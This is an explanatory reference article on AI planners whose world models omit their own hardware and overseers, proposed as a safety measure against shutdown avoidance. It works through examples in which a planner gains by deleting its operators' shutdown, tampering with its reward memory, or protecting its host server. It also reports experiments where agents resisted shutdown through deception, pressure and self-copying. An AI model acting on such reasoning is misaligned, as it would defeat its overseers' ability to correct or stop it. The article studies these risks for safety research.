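# Self-omitting AI planners and tasks in computing infrastructure and AI research

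## What a self-omitting planner is and why it might be safe

A self-omitting planner is an AI system that searches for plans using a model of the world that leaves out the system itself. The model omits the computer the system runs on, its code, and its overseers, meaning the people and systems that run, monitor, correct or shut it down. In a weaker version, these things may appear in the model, but nothing marks them as the system's own. The idea comes from AI safety research, where a long-standing worry is that a capable system with almost any goal would have reason to stop people from switching it off. The hope is that a system that cannot represent its own shutdown will not plan to prevent it.

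A self-omitting planner seems the most natural fit for work like chemistry or bridge design, where the subject has little to do with the machine doing the planning. Running datacenters, training machine learning models, defending networks and studying how to keep AI systems under control seem less natural fits, because that work is about computers and the people who operate them. Whether the idea works there depends on exactly what the planner has to lack, and why lacking it would make the planner safe.

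### How a planner picks a plan

A planner compares possible courses of action by predicting their results, and picks the one that scores best. The part that makes the predictions is the world model. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, give a formal version. Their world model, written ν, takes everything that has happened so far plus a proposed action, and returns probabilities for what the planner will observe next and for the reward it will receive, a number between 0 and 1. Call a rule for choosing actions a policy, π, and let V(π, ν) be the total reward that ν predicts, on average, if the planner follows π. The planner then follows

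π* = argmax V(π, ν),

the policy with the highest predicted total. Past observations shape ν, but the choice itself runs entirely on predictions. If ν has no place for some fact, that fact cannot favour one plan over another.

Suppose an AI planner controls the pumps that fill a town's reservoir, and its goal is to pump as much water as possible over the next ten days. The pumps move 100 cubic metres a day. The operators intend to switch the planner off for good at the end of day six, and the pumps will then stand idle. The planner finds two plans. It can pump every day, or it can spend the first day breaking into the operators' calendar to delete the shutdown and then pump for the remaining nine days.

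If the world model includes the computer and its operators, steady pumping scores 600 cubic metres. Trying to delete the shutdown scores 900 if it works and 500 if it fails. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected score is 500 + 400p, which exceeds 600 when p is greater than one quarter. Above that threshold the planner breaks into the calendar, even if the attempt will probably fail and although its goal is only about water.

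### Why avoiding shutdown serves almost any goal

An instrumental strategy is a step that helps with almost any goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro used a chess-playing robot to argue that such strategies should be taken seriously. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) explained that the robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so any action that lets someone turn it off gets a very low score. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that if the robot's model predicts that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, killing the roboticist becomes a useful subgoal, because the score depends only on chess. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) called these tendencies drives and argued that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

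The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general form of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). If an agent has a goal that extends into the future, then in many possible futures it can do more for that goal if it still exists. This gives it a reason to survive even if its designers gave it no wish to. Bostrom also noted that software can copy itself, so a software agent may have less reason to preserve a particular machine than to keep its goal intact. A self-omitting planner therefore has to leave out its copies and successors as well as the machine it runs on.

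How far the general thesis holds is disputable. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine it and found that even agents with randomly selected desires lean towards preserving those desires and leaving less to chance. This supports Bostrom's claim about goals but falls short of proving that every agent will resist shutdown. The experimental evidence is more direct. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research independently saw AI agents try to avoid shutdown in difficult test conditions. Some agents used deception or pressure, and a few tried to copy themselves to another machine. The paper found no confirmed case of an AI agent trying to avoid shutdown outside controlled research.

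Systems that learn from reward can develop the same behaviour in another way. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system towards whatever has earned it reward, and its standard theory assumes that the system cannot act on the reward mechanism. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that this assumption fails for a general-purpose AI agent, because the computer memory that holds the reward is part of the agent's surroundings. The agent could score best by writing a high number into that memory and then making sure that nobody turned the agent off. An agent that had never tried this in training would need a strong grasp of computing and machine learning to foresee that it would work. A planner whose model of the world left out that memory, or computing altogether, would be in the situation that the standard theory describes.

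### Taking the hardware out of the model

Suppose the designers remove the computer and its operators from the pumping planner's world model. The pumps in the model still respond to commands, and the model predicts that they will keep responding for all ten days, so steady pumping scores 1,000. The search cannot construct the other plan because the model contains no operators, calendar or shutdown. If the designers remove only the computer but keep the calendar, the search can still consider deleting an entry, but that plan scores 900, less than steady pumping, because the deletion takes a day and gains nothing.

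The operators switch the planner off at the end of day six, after it has pumped 600 cubic metres instead of the 1,000 its model predicted. The designers preserve this false prediction on purpose because the arrangement's safety depends on it. The drawback is that a planner that expected to stop on day six might have had good, harmless reasons to arrange its work differently.

Some instrumental strategies also remain useful to a planner that leaves itself out of its model. Seizing a neighbouring town's pumps would move more water whether or not the model includes the planner's own computer. Omohundro's talk lists acquiring resources alongside self-protection, on the grounds that more space, time, matter and energy help with nearly every goal. A self-omitting planner lacks one reason to gather power, which is to keep itself running, but it may have others.

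Cohen and his colleagues try to reach a similar result without any omission. Their design, BoMAI, runs in a sealed room with a human operator and maximises reward only within the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room. Its actions can affect the outside world only after the episode's rewards are settled, so gaining power outside the room would not increase its reward. Cohen and his colleagues argue that BoMAI would therefore keep to its task even if it were omniscient, whereas the argument for a self-omitting planner's safety holds only while the planner remains ignorant of what it omits.

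### Byrnes's self-unaware oracle

The fullest early statement of the idea is a blog post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019). An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Byrnes's version would learn by hiding parts of a vast body of data, such as everything on the internet, and predicting them. He called such a system self-unaware if its world model does not contain the system, any part of it or any of its consequences as "specially-flagged entities".

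The definition allows the world model to include the machine the system runs on. Byrnes imagined the system running on a supercomputer in Mexico. From news stories, the world model might come to include an AI project that uses that supercomputer. Nothing in the model would connect the project with the system doing the modelling, because the model has no entry for "me". Byrnes compared this to David Hume's claim that facts about what is the case never imply what ought to be. He thought that no amount of third-person information yields a first-person point of view.

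People would use the oracle by asking for conditional predictions. To find a treatment for cancer, they would have it search its model for the most likely scenario in which somebody discovers a cure within ten years. The answer might describe a university scientist who combines two therapies, and the people reading it would then combine them. On this basis, Byrnes claimed that manipulation, deception, self-preservation and reproduction were "completely out of the question". He also thought that such systems could help to improve themselves. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, doubted that anyone knew how to build one.

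Byrnes labelled the post "preliminary brainstorming" and later corrected two of its examples. He had first counted any program that turns an input into an output by a fixed computation as self-unaware, but he withdrew that claim. He had also cited an idealised computer running Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that weighs every computable explanation of the data. He conceded that such a computer would select a predictive algorithm, and that it is not obvious whether that algorithm is self-unaware. More generally, designers who search for whatever program predicts best do not decide what that program represents.

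Repeated use creates another difficulty. Once newspapers report that an oracle in Mexico has found a cure for cancer, the world model will include that oracle and predict its behaviour. If the system is then asked about Alzheimer's disease, it might answer that scientists in Mexico consult their oracle and learn a treatment, so its answer would depend on its guess about its own answers. Byrnes proposed asking instead for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to AI oracles.

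Byrnes's safety claim is about an oracle whose advice people carry out. In a footnote to the post, he is much less confident about a system that acts. He wrote that a self-unaware agent would immediately start modelling itself and adjusting to that model, with results that are hard to predict. One commenter argued that the danger comes from selecting outputs by their predicted consequences, and that a system that chooses what to print this way is an agent whether or not its memory holds the sentence "I am running on this specific computer". Self-omitting planners choose actions by their predicted consequences, so only part of Byrnes's case applies to them.

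Another commenter pointed out that evolution has no concept of itself and has still produced much self-preservation. Byrnes replied that bacteria stumble on something useful and their descendants repeat it, whereas a human can foresee that an action will be useful before ever trying it. He held that a self-unaware oracle would do neither, and would protect itself no more often than chance. Repetition is harder to rule out for a planner that keeps learning from the results of its actions in the world. If every version that happens to delay its shutdown earns more reward, training can reinforce the habit even though the world model does not represent shutdown.

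Two years later, Byrnes (2021), in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, implied that the original post was not very good and gave up the term self-awareness. He instead distinguished steps that a program takes purely as part of its computation from steps it takes because of their anticipated effects outside the computation. An example of the second kind is flipping bits in memory to corrupt a neighbouring memory cell and so change the program's own score. He was mildly hopeful that a system trained only on prediction would not start taking steps of the second kind, but he admitted that the barrier to doing so is imperfect. For example, some people suspect that they live in a computer simulation and occasionally try to influence whoever runs it, even though nothing in their experience has ever pointed to anything outside it. He added that proving the world model safe would be a tiny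 step towards proving the complete AI system safe, because the complete system also contains the part that plans.

### STEM AI and the case for not modelling people

Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) discusses STEM AI, which would train only on abstract problems from science, engineering and mathematics, whereas Byrnes's oracle would read everything. Its developers would also use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a trained model's computations, to check that those computations involve nothing outside these subjects.

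The restriction is mainly meant to limit what the model knows about people. A model without detailed knowledge of human behaviour is much less able to trick anyone. Hubinger thought it might also be less likely to become an agent, because modelling agents such as humans pushes a model towards becoming one. He still saw large benefits within the sandbox, from protein folding to nanotechnology, but ruled the design out for work on aligning other AI systems.

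He did not think the sandbox was enough by itself. In the limit, he expected the best possible STEM AI to have instrumental goals that set it against humans, and the hope was that a model confined to its problems would never reach that point in practice. A confined model could still build another model that considers the world outside those problems. Developers would therefore have to prevent any goal-directed search from arising inside the system, or else make sure that the search's objective concerns only its immediate output. They would rely heavily on the inspection tools to do this, and narrow training data would make the system easier to inspect.

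Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the fuller argument against modelling people in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). A check is most useful when the system being checked has no information about the checker. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. People run it on invented city data, and the designs look good. This is decent evidence that the designs are good if the system has no model of human judgement. If it does have one, it may have found designs that suit the judges better than the passengers. They compare this to a student who prepares from old exam papers, whose marks then reveal less about how well the student understands the material.

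They also worry that a small programming error could turn a system with an accurate psychological model of people into one that uses the model to manipulate them. An error that reverses the sign of a goal does less harm when the goal is solving puzzles than when it is satisfying human preferences. They add that a detailed simulation of a person might itself be capable of suffering, and that a model of goal-seeking humans might give rise to goal-seeking parts within the system, though they judge the added danger from such parts to be small.

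Kumar and Garrabrant did not claim that people are easy to leave out. A transit system exists for passengers, and even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever set it. Human evaluation also affects the system from outside. If developers reject designs that look wrong and adjust the system until its designs look right, the process selects for designs that please them. Kumar and Garrabrant considered this pressure weaker than the pressure from a system that models its judges directly.

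### Label, instance and domain omission

These proposals leave out different things, and it helps to have names for the differences. The three names below are this reference's own.

Under *label omission*, the world model may include the machine running the planner, but nothing marks it as the planner's own. Under *instance omission*, the model leaves out the planner's own hardware, code and overseers, but may include other computers and people. Under *domain omission*, the model leaves out whole subjects, such as computers, machine learning or human behaviour. The result in the pumping example depends on which kind of omission the designers choose.

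| World model | Pump every day | Delete the shutdown first, if deletion is certain to work | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing omitted | 600 | 900 | Delete |
| Label omission, link from computer to pumps unknown | 1,000 | 900 | Pump |
| Label omission, link from computer to pumps known | 600 | 900 | Delete |
| Instance omission | 1,000 | Outside the search | Pump |
| Domain omission (computers) | 1,000 | Outside the search | Pump |

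Byrnes's oracle is a case of label omission. The "Scientist AI" of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* is roughly one too. It is a system for answering questions that is meant to lack situational awareness, the ability to use information about itself and its circumstances. Label omission is meant to remove plans that start from the thought "this machine is mine", and it lets the planner keep everything else it has learned about computers and people. The table shows the weak point of label omission. If the model contains a wiring diagram implying that the pumps depend on a certain computer, the planner will protect that computer as it would any useful equipment, even without a concept of itself.

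Instance omission closes that gap by removing the computer and its overseers altogether. Neither Byrnes nor Hubinger proposes exactly this, although Byrnes's request for a scenario without AI oracles comes close, since the model must reason about a world without machines like the oracle. Instance omission is meant to block any plan aimed at the planner's own hardware or the people who control it. The planner could still deceive other people or break into other computers if that served its goal.

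STEM AI is a case of domain omission in which human behaviour is the main subject removed. A planner with no model of people is badly placed to manipulate them, including its overseers. This protection covers only the subjects that are really removed. Engineering includes computer engineering, so a STEM AI might know a great deal about processors and power supplies even if it knows nothing about people. Unless its problems also stay abstract and never describe the machine it runs on, it could find that giving that machine a backup generator improves its results.

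Developers can already remove a subject from an AI system to some extent by filtering the text it learns from. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out medicine, which set their largest models' medical ability back by a factor of 7,000 in training compute. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for documents related to biological threats, whose main classifier used less than 1% of the computation spent on training. The closest experiment to a self-omitting planner is in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose researchers used keywords to find and replace documents that discuss AI. The filter flagged 9.30% of the main training data, and the resulting models had comparable scores on tests of general capability. The researchers considered the filter too blunt for commercial training.

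These experiments tested language models and provide little evidence about planning, but they make domain omission seem feasible for at least some subjects. Instance omission is more selective, since it has to remove one machine and its overseers from a model that keeps others like them. Ordinary development is meanwhile moving in the opposite direction. Leading models have begun to show situational awareness reliably in tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and research on whether developers can prevent it is at an early stage. Anyone who wants a self-omitting planner will have to build the omission deliberately and maintain it while the system does useful work. The next question is which tasks need the knowledge that each kind of omission removes.

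## When leaving something out of a world model costs performance

Leaving something out of a world model makes some of its predictions wrong. This does not always lead to a worse plan, because the planner only needs predictions that rank the best plan first. The omitted knowledge is needed for a task only if it would change which plan the planner chooses.

### Omission cost

*Omission cost* is the performance lost because the planner chose its plan with a world model that lacks something relevant. Let μ stand for the real world, π_full for the plan that ranks first in the full model, and π_reduced for the plan that ranks first in the reduced model. With V(π, μ) as the total that a plan really earns,

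omission cost = V(π_full, μ) − V(π_reduced, μ).

The formula compares what the two plans would actually achieve, regardless of what the models predicted. If the full model is accurate, the performance loss cannot be negative, and it is zero whenever both models rank the same plan first.

In the reservoir example, the model omits the planner's shutdown at the end of day six. If the planner cannot reach the operators' calendar, steady pumping is the best plan whether or not the model includes the shutdown. The omission then doesn't reduce performance, although the planner delivers 600 cubic metres and its model predicted 1,000.

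Now suppose the planner could spend the first day clearing an old channel, which would then bring in 50 cubic metres a day by gravity whenever the pumps are idle. The full model predicts that this would allow five days of pumping and four days of channel water, for a total of 700 cubic metres, compared with 600 from pumping steadily. The reduced model predicts that the pumps can run on all ten days, so clearing the channel appears to lower the total from 1,000 cubic metres to 900. The planner therefore pumps steadily and gets 100 cubic metres less than it would have with the full model.

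If the planner could also delete its shutdown with certainty, the full model would choose that plan and earn 900, and the omission cost would rise to 300. The designers want to give up the extra water gained by resisting shutdown. The formula measures everything by the planner's own goal, so it includes the forgone benefits of both resisting shutdown and using the channel, though only the latter is a reason to regret the omission.

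*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows a standard result in reinforcement learning, that the performance lost by planning on an approximate model is at most the sum of the model's prediction errors for two plans, the truly best one and the one the planner chose. In the channel example, the reduced model is wrong by 200 about clearing the channel and by 400 about steady pumping, so the bound is 600, while the actual loss is 100. The bound is loose here because the model overrates both plans, and errors in the same direction partly cancel when the planner compares them.

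Alver and Precup (2023) studied deliberately incomplete models in *Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning*. In one example, a squirrel has to cross a field to reach a nut while a hawk five times as fast flies back and forth. Bushes along the way offer shelter. A complete model would include the clouds, wind and weather, but the squirrel needs only its own position and the hawk's position and direction. They prove that a planner loses no performance if its model keeps every relevant feature. This follows almost directly from how they define a relevant feature, so it does not help a designer identify those features. The example also shows that a planner usually has to model the body it steers. A self-omitting planner can do this because its model leaves out the computer that does the planning and can still include the pumps or the squirrel.

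A smaller model can even improve performance. When a planner has to learn its model from a fixed amount of data, Alver and Precup's upper limit on its planning loss shrinks as the model gets smaller. Planning also takes less computation. In value iteration, a common planning method, the work per step grows with the square of the number of possible situations, so removing one yes-or-no feature cuts it to a quarter. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a planner with limited capacity should model only what helps it judge plans, and that this principle underlies the success of systems such as MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. AI research therefore already favours leaving out irrelevant things. Self-omission is unusual because designers would keep the omission even where it hurts performance.

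### How a missing thing can matter

A world model may leave out the thing the task is supposed to act on. For example, a planner cannot form a plan to upgrade a server that its model does not contain. This kind of omission usually loses the whole value of that part of the job.

It may instead *disturb the result*. Suppose a planner has to hold a laboratory at an exact temperature, and its own computer, which is not part of the task, heats the room whenever it works hard. The internal model principle in control theory, as *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states it, is that under suitable conditions a controller can perfectly cancel a class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. Most jobs don't require perfect cancellation. An ordinary thermostat reacts to the temperature without modeling where the heat comes from, and a planner that needs to do better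 could model an unexplained heat source in the corner.

Finally, a missing thing may *limit what the planner can do*, as the shutdown on day six does. Designers can often add such a limit to the model without its cause. If the reservoir planner's model includes the pumps stopping after day six, but not the reason, the planner will clear the channel and the omission cost will fall to zero. The search cannot find a plan for keeping the pumps running, because no action in the model affects whether they stop.

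### The planner that restarts its own server

Suppose a planner has to restart and upgrade ten servers, and scores one point for each upgraded server. It runs on server 7, one of the ten. Its model includes all ten servers, but nothing in the model marks server 7 as the planner's own or implies that the planner's commands depend on that server, so this is label omission with the link unknown.

For each server, the planner sends a restart command, waits for the machine to come back and installs the upgrade. It rates every order equally, so it goes in numerical order and predicts that it will finish all ten. It upgrades servers 1 to 6, then restarts server 7, which ends the planning program. Nothing starts that program again, so the remaining four servers are not upgraded.

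Six is a matter of luck. A planner whose host is in position k finishes k − 1 servers. If all ten positions are equally likely, it finishes

(0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9) / 10 = 4.5

servers on average. With a full model, the planner would leave its host until last and upgrade the other nine before stopping. The omission cost is therefore three servers when the host is server 7, and 4.5 on average. Server 7 matters in two of the ways above at once, since the task works on it and the planner can do nothing without it.

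There are three obvious repairs.

| Arrangement | Servers the planner upgrades | Does the omission survive? | Who handles the planner's host? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 6 (4.5 on average) | Yes | Nobody |
| Model the host | 9, or 10 if it can resume after a restart | No | The planner |
| Hard-code an exception | 9 | Yes | The designer |
| Run the planner on an eleventh machine | 10 | Yes | The designer |

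*Modelling the host* gives the planner the missing fact that its commands stop when server 7 stops. The planner can use this fact to put the servers in a sensible order, but also to resist shutdown. If the operators intend to turn server 7 off after the fifth upgrade, the planner now predicts a score of five if it lets them and nine if it prevents them. Even without a planned shutdown, a planner that expects more work next month has a reason to keep postponing its own restart. It is hard to see how a designer could let the planner use the fact for scheduling but not for self-protection.

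*Hard-coding an exception* means the designer removes server 7 from the planner's list and its model, and a person upgrades that machine by hand. For this job, the exception turns label omission into instance omission. If the designer instead added a rule to the model against restarting server 7, the rule would single out that machine and might help the planner work out why. The exception also goes out of date if technicians move the planner to server 3 and forget to change the list. The planner then upgrades two servers and stops when it restarts its own host. The exception must also cover whatever the host relies on, such as the network switch that carries its commands.

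If the planner runs on an eleventh machine, it can upgrade all ten servers, and knowing about its host would not change its plan. Leaving the host out of the model therefore does not reduce performance, as long as the eleventh machine does not depend on the ten. Someone else will eventually have to upgrade the eleventh machine.

The last two repairs require the designer to know where the planner runs and what it depends on. This is easy with ten servers but harder in a real datacenter, where programs move between thousands of machines.

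Learning from experience is a fourth way to close the gap, and it can happen without anyone intending it. The planner can't learn from a single run, because it stops before it can record what went wrong. But if the operators restart it every time and let it read the logs of earlier runs, it can learn that upgrades always stop after server 7 restarts. It will then leave server 7 until last, although it still has no concept of itself. This reduces the performance lost to the omission and gives the planner a reason to protect server 7. Designers who want to preserve the omission would therefore have to control what the planner learns from its failures.

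### Agents outside and inside their environment

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe two imaginary agents that help explain why the ten-server planner fails. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and nothing in the game can change his brain, so he can treat himself as an "unchanging indivisible atom". Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is smaller than it and made of the same kinds of parts, so events in it can damage or change her. She can reason about and improve herself, and no clear boundary separates her from everything else. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded.

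Every real AI system is part of the environment it acts on. A self-omitting planner models the world as if it were outside that environment, like Alexei, the video game player in "Embedded Agency". This works well until its plans affect the machine it runs on.

The standard theoretical example of a dualistic agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed as an ideal of general intelligence. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI assumes nothing in the environment can overwrite its way of choosing actions. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that AIXI would therefore at some point drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens, which is now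 known as the *Anvil Problem*. The ten-server planner makes the same mistake with a restart command.

More information about its hardware may not solve this problem for AIXI. *The Problem with AIXI* describes attaching a scanner that reports the state of AIXI's own transistors. AIXI could then learn exactly how its hardware relates to its computations, but the essay argues that it still would not recognise damage to that hardware as damage to itself. If this is right, some planners would remain self-omitting in one respect however much they learned, because the formula they use to choose actions cannot represent a change to the planner itself. Such a planner could still learn to protect its host, as the ten-server planner can from its logs.

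Putting the planner into its own model can also create new errors. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The agent knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each choice would earn. Given enough time, it can prove that taking the $10 would earn it nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is logically valid because the agent does not take the $10, and any conclusion follows from a false premise. They point out that the choice is easy for someone who can stand apart from the world and think only about external consequences, as a self-omitting planner does. They present the case as a puzzle about reasoning, not a prediction about real machines.

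Wyeth and Hutter found a related difficulty when they changed AIXI so that it predicts its own actions together with its observations. They proved that if an adversary chooses the actions, this agent can fail to learn even an environment that repeats each action back. They do not know whether the agent would ever choose such actions itself. A small correction to the agent's probabilities lets it learn any deterministic environment. For now, the theory of planners that leave themselves out is simpler and better developed than the theory of planners that include themselves.

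### What a general agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest theoretical challenge to leaving things out of a world model. It proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, whether or not anyone designed it to have one. If that environment included the agent's own hardware, a general agent would have to model the hardware too.

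The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent sees the full state. The environment is also *communicating*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and later another, or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

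Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem says that anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When the true probability is 50% and the agent's failure rate is 10%, the estimate is within about 0.075 of the true value for goals of depth 101, and within 0.0075 for goals of depth 10,001. Better agents and agents that can handle longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models.

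The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose an old pump starts on 70% of attempts, and the agent must bet on whether it will start at most r times or more than r times in the next ten attempts. When r is six, "more than six" has a 65% chance, so a good agent chooses it. When r is seven, "at most seven" has a 62% chance, so the agent switches. An observer who sees the switch at seven can infer that the pump starts about 70% of the time. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole model.

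Richens and colleagues tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. A second theorem shows that an agent that pursues only goals for the next step can be optimal without its behaviour revealing anything about the environment's transition probabilities.

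*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that see only part of the environment. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) narrowed it, proving that no imperfect agent of a simple type can keep a fixed failure rate on goals of every depth. It also showed that good performance guarantees an accurate model only for the steps that an agent handles well, and that agents often succeed with a completely wrong model of things their tasks do not involve. In a maze of 625 cells, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door where its model had passed an accuracy test, but it often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were placed where the model had failed the test.

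The theorem has several limits that matter for self-omitting planners. It allows an agent to be ignorant of rare events. The agent could treat an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance as impossible, because the allowed error at depth 101 and a 10% failure rate is about 0.005. The theorem also excludes permanent shutdown, because it assumes the agent can get from any state to any other, and an agent that is off for good cannot. Richens and colleagues also stress that they prove the information exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

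Most importantly, the theorem covers only the environment that the agent's goals are about. An agent that can achieve any goal involving pumps and water levels must encode how pumps and water levels behave, but it can know nothing about the computer it runs on. Cifuentes also notes that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the hidden world behind its observations. Nobody has yet worked out how much of that world it could fail to know.

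The ten-server case is different because the planner's goals involve its own host, server 7. Suppose a technician always brings server 7 back after a while, so that no shutdown is permanent. A planner that can handle every goal involving the ten servers must then encode that commands have no effect while server 7 is down. Its model can still omit the label identifying server 7 as its host, but it now includes the dependence that makes server 7 worth protecting.

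Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, give a way to tell when a planner needs such knowledge. They consider an agent that has to do well in several possible worlds without being told which one it is in. If two worlds call for the same action, the agent can treat them alike. If it has to pass through a situation where the good actions in one world are all bad in the other, its memory must distinguish the two worlds. For example, if only servers 3 and 7 still need upgrading, a planner running on one of them should upgrade the other first. No planner can do well in both cases unless its memory reflects where it is running. If it runs on an eleventh machine, either order works, and it needs no such memory.

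## Datacenter operations and hardware design

Datacenters seem difficult for a self-omitting planner because the work is about computers and the planner is a program running on one. The difficulty depends on when the planner works. In offline design, it produces something for later use, such as a chip circuit or a rule for assigning jobs to machines, and people test the result before installing it. In live operation, it works on systems while customers are using them, often during a failure.

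### What the planner has to model

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that help run online services. It concludes that an agent doing this work needs an up-to-date map linking each service to its software versions, the machines it runs on, the routes between them, its owners and its performance targets. A datacenter planner may also have to deal with power. The table gives this reference's own answer to whether the planner's machine must appear in each part of the model.

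| Part of the model | Offline design | Live operation |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | No, because a design has to suit typical machines | Only if the planner can restart, move or cut off its own machine |
| Workloads | No, because its own jobs can appear as ordinary jobs | Only if its own activity is heavy enough to cause trouble |
| Power | No, because designers can subtract its share from the supply | Only if it chooses which machines lose power in a shortage |
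| Failures | No, because records of other machines' failures will do | Only if it must respond to failures that also stop it |
| Staff who approve changes | No, because they judge the design afterwards | It needs to know whom to alert, and these people are often its overseers |

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, is the best-documented example of offline design. It improves computer programs by repeated trial and selection. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the cycle:

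1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scoring function that tests any version of the program and returns numbers such as its speed.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database and puts it into a prompt, together with other versions and their scores.
3. Google's Gemini language models propose edits. In 2025, a small, fast model supplied many ideas and a larger one supplied fewer but better ones.
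4. The scoring function tests the edited program. Engineers can have it run easy tests first, so that poor candidates drop out cheaply.
5. Promising programs go into the database, which keeps a variety of good ones as well as the best, and the cycle repeats.

According to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025), the starting program can be poor as long as it runs and solves the problem somehow.

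The scoring function serves as a world model here because it predicts how well each candidate would perform if Google installed it. People write this function, so they can decide what it leaves out.

Google's job scheduling shows how little it may need to contain. Software called Borg assigns jobs to machines across Google's datacenters. If it does this badly, a machine can run out of free processors while it still has plenty of free memory, and the memory goes to waste. AlphaEvolve searched for a formula to rank the available machines for each job, and a simulator scored the candidates on past records of Google's workloads and machines. The winning formula was

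score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c is the number of processors the job needs divided by the number the machine has free, and m is the same ratio for memory. The last two terms add up to exactly 2 when c and m are equal, and to more otherwise. The formula therefore favours machines whose free processors and memory are in the same proportion as the job's needs.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.1, and scores −5.8. The first machine scores higher, so the job goes there, and the second machine's memory stays free for jobs that can use it.

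Novikov and colleagues tested the formula on recent records that the search had not used. Google then installed it in all its datacenters, where measurements matched the simulator's results. Borg applies the formula only after checking which machines can run the job, so a bad formula could waste capacity but could not send a job to an unsuitable machine.

The formula uses four numbers for each pairing of a job and a machine. If one of those machines runs part of AlphaEvolve, the formula treats it like any other.

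### Results in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind announced the first results in May 2025 (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025) and published more in May 2026 (*AlphaEvolve*, 2026). In the table, a kernel is a small program written for a particular chip, and a TPU is Google's own AI chip.

| What AlphaEvolve worked on | Announced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling | May 2025 | Recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources |
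| Kernel used to train Gemini | May 2025 | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| Kernel for attention, a central step in language models | May 2025 | About 32% faster |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | May 2025 | Removed unnecessary bits |
| Rules for what to discard when fast memory is full | May 2026 | Better rules in two days, where earlier work took months |
| Circuit for the next generation of TPUs | May 2026 | Google built it into the chips |
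| Spanner, Google's distributed database | May 2026 | 20% less write amplification, the extra writing to storage that each request causes |
| Compilers, which turn source code into runnable programs | May 2026 | Ideas that cut the storage that software takes up by nearly 9% |

Some of these gains are modest. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that other design tools independently found the saving in the 2025 circuit at a later stage. By 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design TPUs. Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, called the new circuit counterintuitive and described the work as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies".

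### Improving its own hardware without representing it

AlphaEvolve has shortened the training of the Gemini models it relies on, but its search did not need to represent that it relies on them. Dean's description makes AlphaEvolve sound like a system deliberately working on itself.

The training kernel that AlphaEvolve optimized multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles. AlphaEvolve varied the rule for choosing the tile size, and the scoring function timed each version on real TPUs. A rule that makes the kernel 23% faster does so whichever model Google trains with it. A planner that accounted for speeding up its own successor's training would still choose that rule, so omitting itself does not make its choice worse. AlphaEvolve's work affects its successor later, when engineers install the kernel and train a new model.

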